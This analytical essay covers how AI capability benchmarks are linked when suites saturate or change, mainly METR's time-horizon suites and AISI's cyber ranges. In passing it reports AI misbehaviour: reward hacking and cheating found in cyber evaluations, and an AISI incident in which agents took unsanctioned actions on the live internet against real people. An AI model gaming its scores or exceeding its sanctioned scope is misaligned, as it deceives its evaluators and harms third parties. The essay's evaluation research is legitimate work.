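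Even closely related tests can produce different results. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, built working exploits for six recent versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each, but that Epoch AI could not get the same result with Chrome. The general index can't predict such differences, which could determine whether a model meets a threshold defined by a particular attack.

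A general index is more useful as a rough check on a cyber link. If the link implies two years of progress in a period when the general index shows six months, the evaluator should look for a leaked task or a changed scaffold, although cyber skills may really have improved faster. An evaluator could also fit the same equation to cyber suites alone, as Epoch AI does for software engineering. Under Epoch AI's rule for including models, each model would need to score between 10% and 90% on at least four cyber suites. As suites saturate, the newest models would be the first to fall short of that minimum.

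## METR's changeovers from one time-horizon suite to the next

METR has changed its time-horizon suite twice since March 2025, and it documented the first change unusually well. In that change, METR kept most of the tasks, reran some of the models and expressed every result in terms of how long tasks take humans, which provided the data needed for each kind of link described so far.

The first suite, version 1.0, had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity; RE-Bench has a few machine learning research projects; and SWAA consists of very short software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* used this suite and found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

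### What version 1.1 kept and changed

In January 2026, METR released version 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. The removed and revised tasks generally had confusing instructions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. Of the revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time and 13 got both.

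That left 102 tasks unchanged. The 13 tasks with only a new human time could also serve as anchors, because the AI models still faced the same problem. Together these tasks make up half of the new suite, far more than the 20% that testing specialists recommend. METR recalculated each model's horizon from the human times of the tasks in version 1.1 instead of using the shared tasks to estimate a conversion between the suites. Human time is therefore the link between the suites, so giving 26 tasks new human times changed the scale as well as the suite.

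The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured rather than estimated human times fell from six to five, so the measured share dropped from 43% to 16%. The extra tasks still made the results more precise at the top of the range. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the horizon estimate.

For version 1.1, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured on version 1.0. Some of the others were no longer available, some had been far from the frontier when they came out, and the oldest would have needed major changes to their scaffolds. METR had run an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before their developer withdrew the models. The version 1.1 results for both models come from those runs, which used METR's old evaluation software.

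METR published horizons on both versions for seven models:

| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Interval for version 1.0 | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 2.5–10.3 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 4.0–16.1 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28–94 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 44–144 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 48–165 | 121 | +29% |
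| GPT-5 | 138 | 68–281 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110–1,268 | 320 | +11% |

Only the November 2023 version of GPT-4 moved outside its old interval, and only barely. But the changes follow a pattern, with horizons falling for the weakest models and rising for the stronger ones. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 GPT-4 on version 1.0 and 59 times as long on version 1.1.

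### Why the trend became faster

The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on version 1.0 to 131 days on version 1.1. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means a growth rate 26% higher. The LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* presented the faster estimates as the update's most important news.

The two trends rest on mostly the same models, however, and METR attributes the change to lower horizons for older models and higher ones for recent models. The speed-up therefore comes mainly from the measurement. The new suite spread the models' horizons further apart, whereas a uniform change in difficulty would have changed every horizon by about the same factor and left the doubling time the same. Matching the standard deviations of the seven models' log horizons, as the linear method does, shows that one doubling on version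 1.0 corresponds to about 1.27 doublings on version 1.1, which is almost exactly the ratio of the two doubling times, 1.26.

Most of the stretch comes from the two GPT-4 versions. Without them, one doubling on the old suite corresponds to only 1.06 doublings on the new one. Both versions have horizons of a few minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that in this range, tasks that take humans longer are barely harder for AI models. The fall from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may therefore reflect only a slight change in the model's performance.

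GPT-4 can't be the whole explanation, because the doubling time for the trend since 2024, which leaves out both versions of GPT-4, also fell, from 109 days to 89. But some 2024 models still had horizons in the same range as GPT-4's, including GPT-4o, whose horizon fell from about nine minutes to five.

METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considers the new suite better overall and worth a slight change in what is being estimated. METR also points out that the new doubling time, 131 days, is within the confidence interval for the old one, 129 to 211 days, but that this is weaker support than it seems. The interval shows how much the result could vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were in both suites.

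METR did not work out how much of the change came from adding tasks, removing them, rewriting them or giving them new human times. It could, for example, calculate each model's horizon twice from the version 1.1 runs, once using only the unchanged tasks and once using only the new ones. If the new tasks gave consistently shorter horizons for the same models, they would be harder than old tasks of the same human length. For the 26 tasks with new human times, METR could recalculate the horizons using the old times, without any new AI runs.

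### The hybrid series

METR also wanted a trend going back to 2019, but it had no version 1.1 results for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. It therefore made a hybrid series that combined these models' old horizons with later models' new ones. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as on version 1.0, although the points fit a straight line slightly less well.

This match is poor evidence that the suites share a scale. The three earliest points are the same in both series, and they strongly influence the slope because they are so much older than the rest. The lower GPT-4 results and higher recent ones mostly make the trend curve upward rather than change its overall slope. A forecaster who looked only at the long trend would miss that the changeover made growth since 2023 look a quarter faster.

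The hybrid series also assumes that the three oldest models would have had the same horizons on version 1.1. This may be roughly true, because their results depend mainly on very short tasks and METR added no SWAA tasks. But the horizons of the two weakest models with results on both suites fell by 35% and 57%. If GPT-3.5's horizon would have fallen by a similar amount, the hybrid series understates growth since 2022.

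### Separating the software from the tasks

When METR changed its tasks, it also switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. The software includes the scaffold, so the switch could change a model's results even on identical tasks.

To isolate this effect, METR ran five models on the version 1.0 tasks with both systems. It then ran three of them on the new suite with both systems as well. For those three models, the results cover every combination of suite and software, which makes this a bridge study of the kind NAEP uses. The horizons, in minutes, were:

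| Model | Old suite, Vivaria | Old suite, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The software made almost no difference on the new suite, but GPT-4o and o3 did better with Vivaria on the old one. Their horizons had wide, overlapping confidence intervals, but those intervals mostly reflect uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite, and here the tasks were identical. METR therefore compared each model's success rates task by task, which is a much more sensitive test. The advantage was statistically significant for these two models but not for the other three. METR also checked whether particular tasks had caused the difference, but only three showed a significant gap, and it found no pattern among the outliers.

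METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the changes in horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon changes little, and the new tasks clearly account for more of o3's change than the software does. The split is less clear for GPT-4o. Changing either the software or the tasks alone lowers its horizon from 9.2 minutes to about six, and changing both lowers it to five, so the software's share of the total fall depends on which change is counted first.

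For o3, the new tasks raise the horizon by 23% with Vivaria but by 53% with Inspect. Some of that gap is probably chance, since models don't give the same results every time. Repeating the runs on one suite with the same software would show how much horizons vary by chance, and so how large a gap needs another explanation.

### How version 1.1 ran out

The new suite was close to its limit from the start. In the January announcement, METR said the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, called the suite "nearly saturated" and said that METR would have to design even longer tasks.

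Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

On 3 March, METR corrected a regularization mistake that had lengthened recent models' horizons. The faulty method penalized steep curves of success rate against task length, so every model's success rate appeared to fall too slowly as tasks got longer. If a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks and its success rate falls by 0.7 logits with each doubling of task length, its 50% horizon is about nine hours. With a slightly flatter curve of 0.6 logits per doubling, the horizon is nearly 13 hours. For a weak model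 that solves only 10% of one-hour tasks, the same flattening shortens the horizon from about seven minutes to five. The mistake therefore tended to lengthen strong models' horizons and shorten weak models' horizons, which made progress look faster. METR's comparison of the two suites predates the correction, so the mistake affects both of its doubling times.

Later that month, METR published a note on how much other choices mattered. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to them because it was the model nearest the suite's ceiling. In one test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only improved its record. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and the suite had too few long tasks to correct the resulting error for long tasks.

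Other curves that METR considered reasonable reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. The predictions were best when every AI model had the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian later also found that a shared slope beat METR's standard method, on 11 of 12 measures. A shared slope also prevents a few odd results on easy tasks from changing only one model's curve.

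The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most models, the change was within 5–10%. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time on four projects that Opus 4.5 had solved at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thinks Opus 4.6 may just be unusually good at this kind of optimization problem.

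METR worried most about the human times in its analysis. It estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates were within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time is overestimated. To test the effect of these errors, METR added more random error to the times, measured how the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested that accurate times would shorten frontier models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

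Most of these alternatives stayed within the published interval, which was already too wide to help forecasters much. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current suite. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours, less than one doubling above a 16-hour horizon. Mythos Preview was the last model on the version 1.1 chart, and the next suite's results came six months later.

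### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published results from a second generation of tasks (TH2). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. They found that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, well past the point where version 1.1 stopped being reliable.

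According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also added more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The 27-hour figure therefore describes work whose success is easy to check. A developer whose capability threshold concerns automating AI research would also need to know how well models choose what to work on. A longer horizon on checkable tasks is only indirect evidence of that.

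The new results are still in human hours, so the old and new suites share an axis, but whether progress appears to have sped up or slowed down depends on which version 1.1 doubling time a forecaster uses for comparison. The new doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days METR calculated for version 1.1 since 2023 but longer than the 89 days it calculated since 2024. It is also easy to attach a rate to the wrong suite. Newsroom America gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which is close to the version 1.1 figure since 2023, whereas METR's original figure was seven months.

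The horizons also don't match a doubling time of 3.6 months. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours when it came out in November 2025. A year later, the best public models had reached 27 hours, which is 2.4 doublings in 12 months, or one every five months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the frontier would have reached about 50 hours.

The gap may reflect a slowdown. The new tasks may also be harder for AI models than old tasks of the same human length, which would shorten every horizon measured on them. Or the old suite may have overestimated Opus 4.5's horizon. The lower end of the model's version 1.1 interval is 2.8 hours, and growth from there to 27 hours in a year would mean a doubling every 3.7 months, almost exactly the reported rate. The gap is therefore within the old suite's margin of error. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human times barely affect the doubling time within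 one suite, but these errors could differ between the two suites.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, after the Opus 4.6 result, this seemed much too low. But the longest horizon in November, measured on the new tasks, was close to the original forecast. Either Opus 4.6's score on a nearly saturated suite exaggerated the pace of progress, or tasks of a given length are harder on the new suite than on the old one.

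Comparing the horizons of models run on both suites is the best way to tell these explanations apart. If Opus 4.5 also has a horizon of about five hours on the new tasks, the two scales agree and growth was slower than one doubling every 3.6 months. If its horizon there is closer to three hours, most of the apparent slowdown comes from the change of suite. Opus 4.6 would be less useful for this comparison, even though its ability is closer to the difficulty of the new tasks, because its horizon on the old suite could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

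## The blind interval before a successor is calibrated

The blind interval lasts from when the error ranges on frontier models' results become too wide to use in a forecast until models score above zero on a successor whose task difficulties have been calibrated and linked to the old scale. During the interval, evaluators can still run new models on the old suite, but the results no longer show how fast frontier models are improving.

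The start of the blind interval depends on how precise the forecast must be. On version 1.1 of METR's suite, the range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about 3 to 12 hours, which equals nine months of progress at 131 days per doubling. The range for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart on 20 February 2026, equals 16 months. For a forecaster who can tolerate a range of up to a year, the interval began with Opus 4.6. A forecaster who can accept a wider range could have kept using the suite until 8 May, when METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

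METR published its next results 196 days after that warning, on 20 November. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, the frontier time horizon would have grown about 3.5-fold (1.8 doublings) over the 196 days with no reliable measurement. Counting from 20 February instead gives 273 days and 5.6-fold growth.

The 27-hour horizon on the new tasks is shorter than this growth would imply, possibly because the two suites' scales differ. If human time is still a reliable link between the suites, the interval closed on 20 November. Otherwise, it stays open until someone compares the results of models run on both suites.

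An evaluator can partly fill the gap afterwards by running the successor on the models released during the interval. The results improve the trend line for later forecasts, but they come too late for decisions about those models' safeguards.

### Where the time goes

Building the tasks can take months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network for testing AI models' hacking skills, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

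A suite that uses human completion times also needs people to attempt the tasks. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that getting two human completion times for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' work and easily cost over a million dollars. Ten specialists working 40 hours a week would need at least eight weeks, or at least 16 with the four attempts per task that METR typically arranges. Failed attempts would add more time, because METR averages only the successful times.

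Evaluators may then have to wait for access to the models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. By November, AISI had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. But all three models in its first Zero Energy results came from OpenAI, so the results can't show whether the network is equally hard for other developers' models.

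Running the models is usually quicker. METR says its roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but it often has to restart runs because its software breaks or a task needs fixing. The evaluator also has to set a limit on computing power before calibrating the successor. AISI found in mid-2026 that raising this limit changes both a model's measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. If the limit changes halfway through, the evaluator has to repeat the earlier runs.

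The last part is checking the results. METR looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change their scores. Skipping this step would be risky, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

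Some of this work can overlap. An evaluator can arrange access while building the tasks, and time people on the first tasks while designing the rest. But timing people early can waste their work if the tasks later change, as some of METR's did.

### How early to start

The old suite's remaining life depends on how far the frontier is below the suite's limit and how fast it is rising. If H is the current frontier horizon, H_max is the longest horizon the suite can measure reliably, and D is the doubling time, then

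remaining life = D × log₂(H_max / H)

If the successor takes L months to build and calibrate, starting today leaves a blind interval of L minus the remaining life. To avoid an interval altogether, the evaluator has to start by the time the frontier horizon reaches

H_start = H_max / 2^(L/D)

Suppose building the tasks takes five months, timing people takes two, and access, runs and checks take one, so L is eight months. The old suite is reliable up to 16 hours, as METR's was, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The evaluator then has to start work on the successor when the horizon is 16 / 2^(8/3.6) = 3.4 hours, about a fifth of the old suite's limit, while that suite still looks far from saturated.

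An evaluator who waits until the horizon is five hours has six months left and will face a two-month blind interval. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of roughly five hours in November 2025, and METR's warning came six months later, in May 2026.

The answer is sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time (months) | Remaining life at 5 hours (months) | Blind interval if work starts at 5 hours | Latest horizon for starting work |
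|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.0 months | 3.4 hours |
| 4.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 months | 4.4 hours |
| 7.0 | 11.7 | none | 7.2 hours |

The last row uses METR's original estimate of the doubling time. An evaluator who relied on that estimate and waited for a horizon of 7.2 hours would have a four-month blind interval if horizons were actually doubling every 3.6 months. Progress also comes in jumps. By METR's estimates, Opus 4.6 raised the frontier from about five hours to 12 in two and a half months, covering three quarters of the doublings left before the 16-hour limit. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but jumps of that size are a good reason to start earlier than the formula suggests.

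For suites scored in percentages, the same calculation works in logits. If scores are usable up to 95%, a frontier model that scores 80% is about 1.6 logits below the limit. At 1.1 logits a year, the pace in the earlier example of apprentice cyber tasks, frontier scores would reach the limit in about 17 months.

The successor also has to suit the models that will exist when it is finished. In the eight-month example, the frontier horizon rises from 3.4 to 16 hours during the work. To last another year at the same pace, the successor must measure horizons up to about 160 hours, or a month of full-time work. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of that length would take 16,000 hours, five times as many as for the 32-hour tasks. Each new suite therefore tends to take longer to calibrate than the last, so the evaluator has to start work on it when the frontier horizon is a smaller fraction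 of the old suite's limit.

### When a harder test goes from no successes to all

Even a successor that arrives on time may not give a usable trend, as AISI's cyber tests show. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The first version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, a newer version in six, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

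Scores like these are noisy but usable. With a slope of 1, an increase from three successes in ten to six in ten is a gain of 1.25 logits, with a standard error of about 0.9.

AISI then built a series of harder networks, the hardest so far being Zero Energy. AISI had planted weaknesses in earlier networks for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find and exploit a route that nobody planted. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

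These results show that the two newer models are far better at this task, but not how much better. Eleven successes out of 11 suggest that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is above about 76%. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed ten times in a row, its true rate would probably be below 26%. With a slope of 1, the gap between those limits is 2.2 logits, or two years of progress at 1.1 logits a year, but the real gap could be much larger.

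It could also be smaller, because the slope is unknown. With a slope of 1, a model's ability has to rise by 5.9 logits to take its success rate from 5% to 95%. With a slope of 5, a rise of 1.2 logits is enough. An evaluator can estimate the slope only from models that sometimes succeed, and no model does yet on Zero Energy.

More runs on the same network would help little. METR's repeated runs showed that models tend to solve a given task every time or never, so the success rate on a single task often jumps from zero to 100%. Measuring a trend requires many tasks of different difficulty, so that models pass them at different times.

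A setup error also gave the models extra starting access to the network. Correcting it would probably make Zero Energy harder, and AISI would then have to rerun all three models before comparing them with later ones.

### Scoring partial progress

An evaluator can get more information from a long attack by recording how far each model gets. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model has the same chance of passing each one, and its first failure ends the run. The results would be:

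| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

When a model's chance of passing each step rises from 80% to 90%, the average number of steps it completes more than doubles. But in ten runs, models at both rates would probably never finish the attack. Partial scores would therefore show progress well before any model finished, and could show whether GPT-5.6 Sol nearly broke into Zero Energy or barely got started.

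Real steps vary in difficulty, so models may all stop at the same obstacle, and one that gets past it may then jump far ahead. Zero Energy has no planned route, so a fixed list of steps could penalize a model that found a shortcut. Broader milestones, such as getting administrator rights or reaching a protected part of the network, would be fairer. Partial scores also have the same ceiling as complete ones, so they can't separate two models that always finish.

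Time and cost can separate two models that solve the same task. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that the next generation of cyber benchmarks should measure how much effort or cost an attack requires. But time and cost also depend on factors besides ability, such as the provider's server speed and prices. Without further calibration, a forecaster can't convert a 60% fall in cost into logits or add it to a series of success rates.

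A suite with several kinds of task measures progress more fully. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a testing lab that works with AI developers and governments, compares the same two generations of models on short cyber tasks. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evading detection. Only the evasion tasks can still measure improvement over GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who used them alone would miss the gains in the other two categories, and one who relied only on Zero Energy would not see that evasion had barely improved.

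Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with AISI's result, but Zero Energy had no active defenders, and the extra starting access may have made it easier to attack. The two organizations may also mean different things by "hardened".

### A pause in testing

Safety problems in the tests themselves can also lengthen a blind interval. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber test. In its *Incident Report*, AISI says that in 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations.

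AISI had been comparing an existing test network with a new one by running seven models on both. This is the overlap design described earlier, so the incident interrupted work that could help link two cyber tests. AISI had given the agents open internet access, as a human attacker would have, and had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards.

AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that most evaluation work could resume that week. The pause lasted about two months. At METR's doubling time, the frontier time horizon would have grown by about half in that period.

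Before restarting, AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reassessed the design of its evaluations. These changes could affect the link as well as the schedule. If models score higher with open internet access, a model tested in July would outscore an equally capable one tested in October, and progress between the two dates would look slower than it was. AISI could measure the effect by rerunning some of the seven models under the new controls.

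An evaluator planning a successor should therefore allow for interruptions. In the earlier example, a two-month pause would raise the lead time from eight months to ten, so work would have to start by the time the horizon reaches 2.3 hours rather than 3.4.

### Biology tests with and without a history

In biology, parts of the existing suites are still useful. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. They compared generations of models using item response theory and a taxonomy for interpreting what the tasks measure. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a group of harder ones still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

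An overall score can hide gains on hard tasks. Suppose a biology suite has 80 tasks that models solve 99% of the time and 20 hard ones on which the success rate rises from 20% to 50% in one generation. The overall score rises only from 83% to 89%. A forecaster who treated all the tasks as equally difficult would estimate a gain of 0.5 logits, while the hard tasks alone show a gain of 1.4. With results for each task, an evaluator can recover the larger figure and delay the start of the blind interval without building anything new. The hard tasks would also be good candidates for anchor tasks in a successor.

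Gains are concentrated in hard tasks partly because models can't improve on tasks they already solve. The concentration therefore doesn't show that AI developers are making special progress on dangerous skills. The link between the hard tasks and real-world risk is also theoretical, so a rising score on them is better evidence that models are becoming more capable than that they have crossed a threshold.

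OpenAI has meanwhile introduced biology tests with no track record. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three exploratory ones. In Bio-Probe, which OpenAI built from 21 unpublished experimental results supplied by seven academics, a model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a given hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, a model has to develop new computational methods for problems such as predicting protein stability, and accuracy and novelty are scored separately. The third test, by Sequitur Research, simulates several weeks of laboratory work in which a model has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance.

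None of the descriptions that Turner quotes mentions a link to an earlier suite. For the laboratory test, OpenAI also says it does not yet have a threshold for what would be concerning. A forecaster with a score on that test therefore has no trend to extend and no threshold to project toward.

Bio-Probe would also be hard to use as a long-term measure. Its unpublished results protect it from leaks only until the academics publish them. The test is small, too. If a model had to say whether each of 21 experiments supported a hypothesis, a score of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 21 points either way. EUREKA-Bench would require a forecaster to track accuracy and novelty as separate trends or decide how to weigh them against each other.

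OpenAI could run older models on all three tests now, rather than wait for its next model, to start a history of scores. If some of those older models also have middling scores on an established suite such as the Virology Capabilities Test, the same runs would show how closely scores on the new tests track scores on the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol is an obvious candidate, but Zero Energy shows the risk of relying on a single older model. If that model scores zero, OpenAI would have to test models of intermediate ability, or add easier tasks, before it could estimate a rate of progress.

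## Estimating capability while no calibrated suite exists

During a blind interval, evaluators still have to make decisions about new models, and forecasters still want a point to add to the trend line. Without a calibrated successor, both groups have to use less direct evidence.

### Transcripts of solved tasks

Two models can both score 100% but solve the tasks differently. One may go straight to a software flaw while the other tries a dozen dead ends first. The transcripts, which record each model's reasoning, messages and tool use, show this difference. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study by the research program LASR Labs and partner institutions, tested whether transcripts of solved tasks can predict performance on harder ones.

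Researchers can't check such predictions on a suite that is saturated today because they don't have the correct answer, so the team simulated saturation with past models. They sorted models into half-year groups of seven or eight and used each group as references to predict the abilities of the next group, the targets. In science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, they counted a task as solved only if the three strongest reference models all got it right. The cyber tasks came from Cybench and the similar InterCode.

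The team then used an item response model to measure every model's ability on only the unsolved tasks. The prediction methods could use the reference models' abilities but not the target models'. They were also limited to transcripts of successful attempts, so they could not infer a target's ability from its success rate.

In the most successful method, pairwise judging, a language model reads a task and two correct transcripts and picks the one it thinks came from the more capable model. The judge is one of the three strongest references. It compares each target with each reference on up to 100 tasks, and sees every pair in both orders in case it favors whichever transcript comes first. It also compares the references with one another. Since their abilities are known, those comparisons show how strongly the judge's preferences follow real differences:

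log-odds of being preferred = k × difference in ability

The team fitted k separately for each benchmark. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate for a target:

estimated ability = reference's ability + log-odds / k

Suppose a reference has an ability of 1.0, k is 0.8, and the judge prefers the new model in 150 of 200 comparisons. The log-odds are ln(150/50) = 1.1, so the new model's estimated ability is 1.0 + 1.1/0.8 = 2.4. The final estimate is a weighted average over all the references and benchmarks, and the method pulls it toward the references' average ability when the evidence is weak.

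The team compared pairwise judging with three cheaper methods. One used simple text features, such as length and the number of tool calls. Another used embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers, and the third had a judge rate single transcripts from 1 to 10. The baseline used scores alone. Because every target has a perfect score on the transcripts shown, it gave them all the references' average ability. The mean squared errors for 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026 were:

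| Method | Cyber | Coding | Mathematics | Science | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only (baseline) | 1.39 | 2.14 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| Text features | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 1.29 | 1.69 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Single-transcript ratings | 1.48 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the squared error by a factor of about 5.3, so the typical error fell from about 1.2 units of ability to 0.5. The study's main test also penalized overconfident predictions, and on that test none of the cheaper methods was significantly better than the baseline overall. Pairwise judging was significantly better in coding and cyber, but not in science or mathematics.

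The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. A forecaster would at least extend the trend. The study's ability estimates for all its cyber tasks average about 0.0 for early 2025 models and 0.6 for late 2025 models. Adding the same gain predicts 1.3 for early 2026, when the actual average was about 1.5. The error is 0.2, compared with 0.9 when assuming no progress. In mathematics, the same extrapolation would have been about 0.7 too high because progress slowed. Transcripts can also distinguish between models released at the same time, which a trend line can't.

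The simulated saturation was also milder than real saturation, since weaker models could still fail tasks that the top three references had solved. When the team kept only tasks that every reference and target had solved, pairwise judging's error rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. On cyber tasks it rose from 0.19 to 0.40 times, and on science tasks pairwise judging became worse than the baseline. A suite that every new model solves completely is closer to this stricter test.

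### When the new models are a different kind

The team also repeated the test on earlier periods. Pairwise judging failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten periods in mathematics and science. The worst failure was in mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, entered the data. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three targets that were not reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were. The judge placed those five 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. Average mathematics ability rose by about 1.1 units over the following half-year, so this error amounts to a year or more of progress. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the squared error by only about half.

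This is a serious weakness for forecasting, because forecasters most need other evidence when new models depart from the trend. When progress is steady, a trend line already gives a fair estimate. A new training method can cause a departure and also change what a capable model's transcript looks like, so the judge's calibration on older models no longer holds. Extending the trend would also miss the jump, so agreement between the judge and the trend line is little reassurance that no jump has happened.

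The calibration also becomes less accurate as the reference models get older. For science targets from early 2026, the error was 0.25 with references from the previous half-year, 0.47 with references from a year earlier and 10.39 with references from 2023. During a real blind interval, the newest models have no measured abilities, so they can't serve as references. After a year, the evaluator's error would be about 0.47, which is no better than assuming that the new models match the previous half-year's average.

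Accuracy also depends on access to full transcripts. In cyber, removing the models' reasoning from the transcripts raised the error from 0.20 to 0.75, and removing their tool use raised it to 0.79. Providers of closed models often hide the reasoning. Even without it, pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six closed models the team tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on coding, the one domain tested for those models.

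The judge may also reward style. In the study's example, two models correctly answer a question about quantum mechanics, and the judge prefers the one that writes out a derivation but misses a false statement in that derivation. Training models to show more steps might therefore raise their estimated ability without making them more capable.

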